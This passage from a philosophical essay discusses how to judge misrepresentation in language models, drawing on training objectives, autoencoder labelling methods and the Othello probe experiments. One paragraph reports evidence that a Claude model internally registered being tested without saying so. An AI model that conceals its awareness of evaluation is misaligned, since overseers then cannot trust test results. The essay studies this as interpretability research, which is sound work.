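*Representation in large language models* (2025) goes further and drops the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success on a particular task, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. That is a good reason not to treat every failure as a sign of misrepresentation. But calling a representation mostly inaccurate still requires a standard of accuracy.

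### Training objectives and task functions

Harding gets her standard by stipulating a task, made up of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. This is enough to run the tests, but another researcher could stipulate a different task and reach a different conclusion about the same state. To help explain why the state has its content, a standard must come from facts about the system.

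Similarity between networks can't provide this standard. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", large networks arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this similarity doesn't establish what the networks represent and doesn't distinguish accurate states from errors. Two networks could be similar because both wrongly treat the square and the rhombus as the same.

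A more promising source is the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the network to minimise or maximise. Most language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The usual penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 90 per cent of the training texts complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 10 per cent with "Sydney". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.47 bits. A model that gives "Canberra", the true answer, a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has a higher average penalty of about 0.68 bits. The objective therefore favours matching what people write, including their mistakes.

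*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector to their activations. When the team took the vector from a question about Poland and added it to the state for "China", the output could change to "Beijing", although such interventions had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The vector might represent the relation between a country and its capital, or only a pattern in how people use the names.

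To separate these possibilities, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to predict text, because most people would still write "Warsaw". The pre-training objective is to predict text, so by that standard the vector represents a pattern in how people use names.

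The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a more general account based on task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. As Williams explains it, a behaviour succeeds if it has the kind of result that helped create or maintain it in the past. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark things because those things were usually flies, or nutritious, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed. Landau and Keren note that on Shea's account learning can take the place of evolution, so language models could have contents too.

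For a model that has only been pre-trained, this account gives the same content as the objective, because the changes to the network depended on the next word, not on whether the text was true. But many models are then trained further on human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. If the reviewers prefer true answers, truth has helped to stabilise the model's behaviour. The vector could then represent the relation between countries and their capitals, and "Warsaw" would be an error in Williams's example.

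It is not clear that truth is the right stage in this process to use as the standard for the model's answers. A fact affects the model only through the reviewers' beliefs, their preferences and the second network's scores. Reviewers who believed that Sydney was Australia's capital would reinforce "Sydney". The model's task might therefore be to give true answers, answers that reviewers believe, or answers that score well. Dretske faced the same problem with the button, the doorbell and the eardrum. Reviewers are usually right, so one could argue that truth best explains the training, but this argument is weaker where reviewers share a misconception. The standard would be clearer for a model trained on sums that a reliable program checks.

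Reviewers' beliefs and preferences also have content, as do the teacher's intentions in Dretske's theory. Relying on them is not circular if we can explain human thought first, but it means this kind of training can't explain how content arises in general.

### Errors that a system can detect

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases the standard for when a state is wrong on how the system corrects itself. On this theory, if learning from errors changed the state, it would probably come to indicate some property better, and that property is what the state represents now. When a toddler calls a tiger a "big kitty", her concept can already mean "cat", because she will probably learn to exclude tigers.

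Buckner argues that a system can get evidence of a mistake without comparing its state with the content that the state will eventually have. This is his reply to the objection that the theory is circular, because a state seems to need content before it can be wrong, yet is supposed to get its content through the correction of errors. An animal that takes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake and can adjust what it counts as a duck. This requires simpler states for quacking and feathers, but Buckner thinks that evolution and simpler kinds of learning can explain their contents first. He rules out training in which a programmer provides the right answers, because the programmer would then be making the corrections that the theory is supposed to explain.

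A frog that keeps snapping at pellets no matter how often it catches them has no content of this more demanding kind, but ravens may. Buckner describes an experiment in which ravens learned to steal hidden food by looking through a peephole. Later, when they were hiding their own food near an open peephole and heard recordings of another raven, they guarded it as if they were being watched. No other bird was in view, so they couldn't have been responding to the direction of another bird's gaze. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represent seeing and not just lines of gaze.

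Buckner's theory is about whole animals, so applying it to one direction in a language model extends it. It fits pre-training fairly well, because the text supplies the correction without anyone having to label it. It also leads to a different verdict on "Warsaw". If newspapers would eventually report the capital's move to Kraków, further training would change the model's answer to Kraków, so we could already count "Warsaw" as an error. But further training won't remove a myth that is never corrected in print.

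A bigger difficulty is that companies often stop changing a model's weights before people use it. If a state has content only when the system can learn from its errors, the model's states may lose their content when training ends. We could ask instead what would happen if training resumed, but the answer depends on the kind of training. More pre-training would make a state match patterns in text more closely, while more feedback from reviewers would move it towards what they prefer.

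### Whether predicting a falsehood is a mistake

The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a related objection. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, we can call this a mistake by our standards, as we can with a false statement in Wikipedia. But if the model's task is to predict text, and the text does continue that way, it has done that task well.

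The objection is right about the output, but that doesn't rule out errors in the internal states. Suppose a story describes a large animal in a dark field, and a model enters a state it usually enters for horses. It predicts "neighed", but the next word is "mooed". The state has led to a bad prediction, even if we judge the model only on predicting text. A reader's comment on the dialogue makes a similar point about a person who mistakes a cow for a horse at night. On the commenter's view, this is a mistake because the person has the wrong expectations about what a torch would reveal.

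Harding's test applies here too. A researcher could move the state towards "cow" and check whether "mooed" becomes more likely. If the story gave no clue about the animal, "horse" may have been the best guess, but the state could still be inaccurate, just as people can misjudge heights in an Ames room even when their eyes work properly.

A text predictor can also accurately represent someone else's false belief. In an essay by someone who thinks the earth is flat, a state that represents the author's opinion would help the model predict the next sentence. Changing that state to match the earth's real shape would make the prediction worse. This is evidence that the state represents what the author thinks, not that the model has a false belief about the earth.

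The dialogue suggests that training can give a state the function of responding to horses, even if the state sometimes responds to cows. Another commenter doubts that training pushes any particular part of a network towards such a tidy function. A network could recognise objects perfectly using units that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as the units together gave the right answer. Training adjusts individual weights according to their effect on the final output. We may therefore have good reason to say that the network made a mistake without being able to say which state was wrong.

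The mistake may even come from the method used to identify the state. If a latent responds to cats and sometimes to raccoons, the network may be confusing the two, or the method may have combined two separate states. Another commenter adds that later layers may correct an earlier error. Ablating the latent would help distinguish these cases, because a real confusion should affect what the network does with raccoons.

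### Known training histories

Teleosemantics, which derives a state's content from its function, could be easier to apply to neural networks than to animals. Harding reports the view that task functions are easier to specify for networks. Engineers can also keep a network's training data, its objective and copies of the network from different stages of training, whereas there is no record of what the ancestors of frogs snapped at.

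The records are most useful for finding out whether training ever discouraged a particular response. Suppose an image classifier has a state that occurs for horses and for cows at night. If its training pictures included cows at night and the objective penalised the answer "horse" for them, then training discouraged this response, and we have good reason to call it an error. Without such pictures, training never discouraged it. A commenter on the dialogue raises this problem for evolution, where we can usually only guess whether an animal's ancestors ever met a cow at night, whereas we can search a network's training set.

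But even complete records may not determine a state's content. In Buckner's example, a bird learns to catch flies, and its state may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which correlate with the reward. Requiring a perfect correlation would settle which of these the state represents, but would leave no room for mistakes during learning. A researcher could calculate the corresponding correlations for a network, but choosing the strongest might again give the state the content "horse, or cow at night".

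A researcher can also retrain a network on different data, but nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs under different conditions. Adding cows at night to the training set would show whether the state comes to exclude them. On Buckner's theory, the result would be direct evidence of what the state already represents, whereas on a theory where content depends only on past history, it would show what the state would represent after a different history.

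Language models raise a further complication because their developers train them for more than one thing. Pre-training favours likely text, and later training favours answers that people prefer. Harding adds that selection also happens between models, since less successful ones soon fall out of use. We may never know which stimuli shaped the frog's behaviour, but even an engineer who knows every step of a language model's history may still have to decide which part of it gives a state its function, because that history can support more than one standard of error.

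## Naming what has been found

In most of the experiments described so far, the researcher named the content before searching for its vehicle. Devbunova labelled prompts as tests before training a probe, and Harding's investigator labels words as nouns or verbs before looking inside BERT. Some methods for studying artificial networks try to find a vehicle first and name its content afterwards, so that the name cannot influence the search.

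### Latents first, labels later

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts at a time. In an early example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of latents from a language model with a single layer. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record its activations at one layer.
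2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few latents. Each latent has a fixed direction and, for any given activation, a strength, which is usually 0.
3. For each latent, collect the passages that activate it most strongly.
4. Have a person or another language model read the passages and propose a description.
5. Use the description to predict how strongly new passages will activate the latent, and compare the predictions with the real strengths.

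If the latents have directions d₁ to dₙ and strengths f₁ to fₙ, the rebuilt activation is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant. A common version of the training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

which is the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength. Suppose activations have two coordinates, b is 0, and the autoencoder has latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly by using the first two latents at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. But it could also use the third latent alone at a strength of 2, which the penalty favours. As this example shows, there can be more latents than coordinates.

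The first two steps assume nothing about what any latent represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training would succeed just as well if nobody could make sense of the latents. The researcher does assume that activations are sums of a few directions, but this concerns the vehicles of representation rather than their content. The researcher also chooses the text, which affects which latents emerge. For example, a collection of recipes is unlikely to produce a latent for chess openings.

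The fourth step introduces human vocabulary, and the fifth tests it only partly. If all the passages that activate a latent are recipes, "cooking" and "instructions" may be equally good at predicting how strongly it activates, unless the test includes other instructions, such as a repair manual. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who first automated this kind of labelling, for neurons in GPT-2, acknowledged that a label can score well even if it describes something that merely correlates with what the neuron does.

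Interventions can test a label in another way. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A latent labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that latent and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The label could have failed this test, for instance if the latent had only indicated that the question was about geography. These latents came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the researchers measured the effect on the original model's answer.

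### Describing activations in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with English text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

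1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The team's autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Here human vocabulary enters before the main training. Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to this initial style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

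Šekrst and Geld argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes what the activation does. The verbaliser could in principle write "state 4,071", and a reconstructor that had learned which activation has that number would score perfectly. But a reader would learn nothing about the activation's content from that description.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from summer 2026, tested how much the initial descriptions matter. It trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another that began with deliberately false descriptions. In one of these, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile art came from Portuguese fishing villages. Both autoencoders then received the same reconstruction training. Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and rated how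 true each was of its passage, with partial credit.

| | Ordinary initial descriptions | False initial descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the two reconstruction scores were almost equal, although the ordinary autoencoder's claims were about eleven times as accurate. A claim that is false of the passage can still be true of the network's internal state if the network represents the passage incorrectly. But it is hard to believe that Qwen represents nearly everything incorrectly in just the way that Claude's false descriptions suggest. A false description can therefore pass a test based on reconstruction alone.

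The training did remove some of the content of the initial descriptions. In another version, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, and the sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the main training. The descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that appears in all of them doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim can remain after training if it varies with the activation.

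The false descriptions may also have worked because they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started with only the part of each description about the end of the passage scored 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect in a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. That version's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system. According to the paper, this is not a major problem at present, because the system did no worse on most of its other evaluations.

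Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and descriptions of larger models seem more accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims about a passage's theme 64 per cent of the time, about named entities 28 per cent and about details 24 per cent. Yet its reconstruction score is 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. As Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. With a strong enough change, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead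 of "rabbit" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. This effect is harder to explain as the model simply repeating inserted words, because the only word inserted was "penalty".

The team then looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. These signs appeared more often in the descriptions when the model was being tested, and less often when the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Devbunova's probe had the same weakness. The signs also appeared in the descriptions of two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Those descriptions may have reflected the topic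 of the conversation rather than the model's belief about its own situation.

### Black and white, mine and yours

A series of experiments on the board game Othello shows how researchers can revise a label. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

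Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated legal games. It received no information about the board or the rules. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained model. To check that the model had not just memorised games, the team trained another on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02 per cent.

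The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent, but on more than 25 per cent when the model was untrained. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

To test this, they intervened in 1,000 positions, adjusting the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, and the average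 fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The labels "black" and "white" had therefore passed a demanding test.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They could then read the board with a linear probe and change a disc by adding a vector to the activations. The table gives their results alongside those they report for the earlier probes. With no intervention, the average was about 2.7 errors per position.

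| | Black or white, linear | Black or white, non-linear | Mine or yours, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Errors after changing a disc's owner | Not reported | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Errors after removing a disc | Not reported | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Some algebra explains the pattern. For any disc, let m be 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

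c = m × t.

Suppose the activations store m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour would calculate w₁m + w₂t + b and answer "black" if the result was positive. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so the probe needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0.

Adding these gives b > 0. But by the same reasoning, the two cases in which the disc is white require b < 0, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. A non-linear probe can, because it can in effect multiply m by t. On average, about half the squares are empty during a game. A linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore be right about 75 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found.

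### What corrected the label

If we know whose turn it is, we can work out a disc's owner from its colour, and vice versa. The non-linear colour probe's accuracy therefore can't show that the network represents colour rather than ownership. The first set of interventions can't show this either, because changing a disc's colour while the turn stays the same also changes its owner.

The simpler intervention can distinguish the two labels. Adding the vector for "mine" on White's turn should make the disc white if the vector stands for "mine", but black if it stands for "black". If the test positions included both players' turns, an average of 0.10 errors is strong evidence against naming the vector "black". This evidence does not depend on a preference for linear codes. Some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, also attended only to one player's moves,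 switching between odd and even positions in the list as the turn changed.

However, this evidence concerns one vector. To conclude that the whole network represents ownership and not colour, we also need a reason to discount information that takes an extra calculation to extract. Someone who accepts non-linear codes could say the network represents both. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar difficulty by imagining a network that calculates gravity, in which one neuron stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may depend on what we regard as a natural feature.

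The preference for linear codes therefore helped researchers correct the label, because it gave them a reason to keep looking after they had found an accurate non-linear probe. But the preference was not enough by itself, since a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" might also have been only 75 per cent accurate. Using the linearity assumption this way is not viciously circular, because the assumption doesn't favour any particular content.

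Later work supports the revised label. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model in effect alternates between playing Black and playing White, so ownership suits its task better than colour. The paper's linear probe worked even on a single-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) covers seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen. It reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching internal states to the board without supervision. The models also learned similar features of the board, so the original result does not seem to be specific to one network.

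Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected latent for discs that have just changed colour. Subtracting it reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49 when the target was a board on which the disc had not changed. They found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first from which a probe can read the whole board. It may sometimes use a shortcut that does not require the full board, although changing the board state still affected its moves at this stage.

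Even the improved label implies more than the experiments establish. "Mine" suggests a player with possessions, but "belongs to whoever moves next" would fit the results equally well. The vector might also represent a fact about the list of moves rather than a disc on a board. In a legal game the list determines every disc, so no input can separate these two features.

### Finding a representation without interpreting it

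The Othello researchers knew the rules of the game, which gave them good candidate labels. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask what happens if a language model uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a structure a xeno-representation.

Experimental identification and semantic interpretation are separate tasks. Experimental identification means locating an internal structure, reproducing its pattern of activity and intervening on it with stable effects. Semantic interpretation means saying in human terms what the structure represents. Researchers might find a direction that becomes active for certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and social situations, and show that suppressing it changes the model's plans. They could study this direction in detail without knowing what to call it. Sparse autoencoders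 already provide a similar case, since training produces their latents before anyone labels them.

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. Let Z be the set of a network's possible internal states. Any way of dividing these states into two groups defines a property, so the possible properties are the subsets of Z. A description is a finite string of symbols, and we can put all finite strings in a numbered list. But if Z is infinite, its subsets are too numerous to list, as Georg Cantor proved. So some properties must lack a finite description.

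Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. If it has N members, there are 2ᴺ properties, and each has a finite description, such as a list of the states it covers, but that description can be very long. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so nearly all the properties need longer ones.

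This does not show that any trained network has a xeno-representation, and Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that it does. They stress that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that the network never uses. The infinite version also cannot help, because any distinction that a trained network draws has a finite description. The network is a finite file of numbers and rules for using them, so we can describe the distinction with an instruction such as "run this file and check whether unit 12 exceeds 0.3". No actual network could therefore use a property that has no finite description.

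"Unit 12 exceeds 0.3" is not an interpretation, because a distinction can have a short description in terms of the network's units and still correspond to no human concept. Whether this happens in trained models is an empirical question that counting possible descriptions cannot answer.

Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about how researchers choose what to look for. Probes need labels, and methods that compare prompts need a person to choose the distinction between them. Researchers also tend to judge unsupervised methods by whether people can label the results. The many findings of familiar concepts, such as refusal and sentiment, may therefore reflect the methods as much as the models. This is a limited version of the objection that interpretability presupposes content. Each experiment may have been able to fail, but the concepts found by the successful ones are a biased sample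 of what models contain.

To find xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues recommend looking for structures whose effects remain stable while attempts to label them give weak or changing results. They want interventions as well as correlations, because Menon and colleagues found latents that correlate with interpretable features of the input but have little effect on what the network computes. Unstable labels are weaker evidence, because the labelling may be at fault. For example, the Qwen autoencoder with false initial descriptions would mislabel even an ordinary state.

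Researchers who identify a structure in this way still have to choose a range of inputs and an effect to measure, but they can do so without guessing the structure's content. The effect could be as odd as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". This seems to avoid the charge of circularity, but only because the researchers have not yet claimed any particular content. They have shown that the network uses a structure that tracks something, but not when that structure would be wrong, so calling it a representation still goes beyond their evidence.

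### Whether investigators choose the name

Suppose researchers have found a cell that responds to faces and to face-like shapes, including two dots above a curved line. Heemskerk (2025) uses this example in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* to explain Egan's view, which he opposes. On that view, the researchers may say that the cell represents faces because they are trying to explain how people recognise one another, and the word "face" makes the connection clear to readers.

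Egan thinks that evidence limits what researchers can name a system's states. To interpret the states as representing share prices, they would need evidence that the states track the market. But several contents fit the same tracking evidence, and she holds that the researchers' purposes determine which one to use. What she calls the theory proper consists of the mathematical function that the system computes, the processes that compute it, and the facts about which internal states vary with which features of the world. She argues that this is enough to explain how the system succeeds or fails at its task. She calls the content a "gloss" that connects the theory to the ability it explains.

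A gloss can still be useful in research. The vision scientist David Marr called one structure in his theory an EDGE, and Egan suggests that such a name can serve as a placeholder for details the theory will supply later. Similarly, someone describing an Othello game could say a state of the network represents a black disc, while someone explaining how the network calculates legal moves could call it "mine".

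If Egan is right, the charge of circularity is mistaken, because researchers discover only what a state tracks and what it does. Either finding can contradict their expectations. They then choose the label "face" instead of inferring it, so they can't have assumed it in order to prove it. Their reasoning becomes circular if they later treat this choice as evidence, for example by dismissing the cell's response to two dots and a curve as an error because the cell represents faces. Egan's view also can't explain how content arises in general, because the researchers' purposes have content too.

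Heemskerk accepts Egan's standard for what counts as part of a scientific explanation but argues that content sometimes meets it. His main example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's (2017) experiment on face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape, such as face width and eye height, and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. To get the shape measurements, they marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and calculated which combinations varied most. They then showed the monkeys new faces with random values for all 50 numbers.

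Chang and Tsao found that a cell's response depends on a weighted sum,

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀,

where the f's describe the face and the a's are the cell's own weights. In one part of the brain most cells had their largest weights on shape, and in another most had them on appearance. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same mathematical function, so the researchers must have distinguished them by content.

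Egan could reply that different weights make a different function, and that she already counts the link between certain weights and the shape of a face among the facts about tracking. Heemskerk anticipates both points and answers that the mathematics does not determine the weights, which can be explained only by the facial features to which the cell responds. He adds that tracking is too broad to be content. Faces usually come with hands, for instance, but hands play no part in recognising a face.

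Heemskerk narrows the candidates by requiring that earlier stages of the brain be able to detect a feature and later stages be able to decode it. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to cells that treat any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher watching the neuron could distinguish the two colours, but the rest of the brain could not, so the difference between them can't be part of the neuron's content.

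This limit does not depend on what the researcher finds interesting, and a test of the later cells could refute a proposed name. The limit may even count against "face". Heemskerk agrees with Egan that "face" is only a gloss in Chang and Tsao's work, because they never define it precisely or show that the brain decodes it. He defends only a technical sense of "shape", fixed by their measurements. If he is right, the charge fails for that narrower name. Chang and Tsao began with photographs of faces and their own list of 50 numbers, but the cells' responses could have been unrelated to the numbers for shape.

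Heemskerk's argument is more convincing about which features a cell uses than about when its response is a mistake. If later cells can decode the shape of a face, they can presumably also decode the pattern that such a face produces on the retina. An illusion could produce the same pattern without a face of that shape, and we could not tell from the limits on decoding whether the cell's response would then be a mistake. The evidence about decoding is also incomplete. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells and inferred that the brain might do something similar. Heemskerk agrees that this inference needs further testing.

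In the Othello network, his approach gives a better reason to choose "mine" than a general preference for linear codes. Later layers can use ownership directly but would need an extra calculation to recover colour. A researcher would still have to check whether they perform that calculation.

Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* argues that we can understand why scientists talk about representation without first defining it. On this account, the talk helps them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device, calculated the positions of the sun and moon. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, by reference to the moon's uneven motion. Describing it this way helps them work out how the part operates, whether or not it represents the moon in any deeper sense.

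Similarly, a researcher who says that a network represents an Othello board may be using the board as a model of the network's causal structure, and that model may not fit. It fits well when changing one disc in the network's internal state changes the predicted moves in the right way. It fits less well late in the game, when the network often finds the legal moves before a probe can read the full board. Being able to check the fit makes the name useful and open to correction. But fit is not a standard for judging whether the network's state is wrong about a disc, because a poor fit could mean either that the network made an error or that the researcher chose the wrong model.
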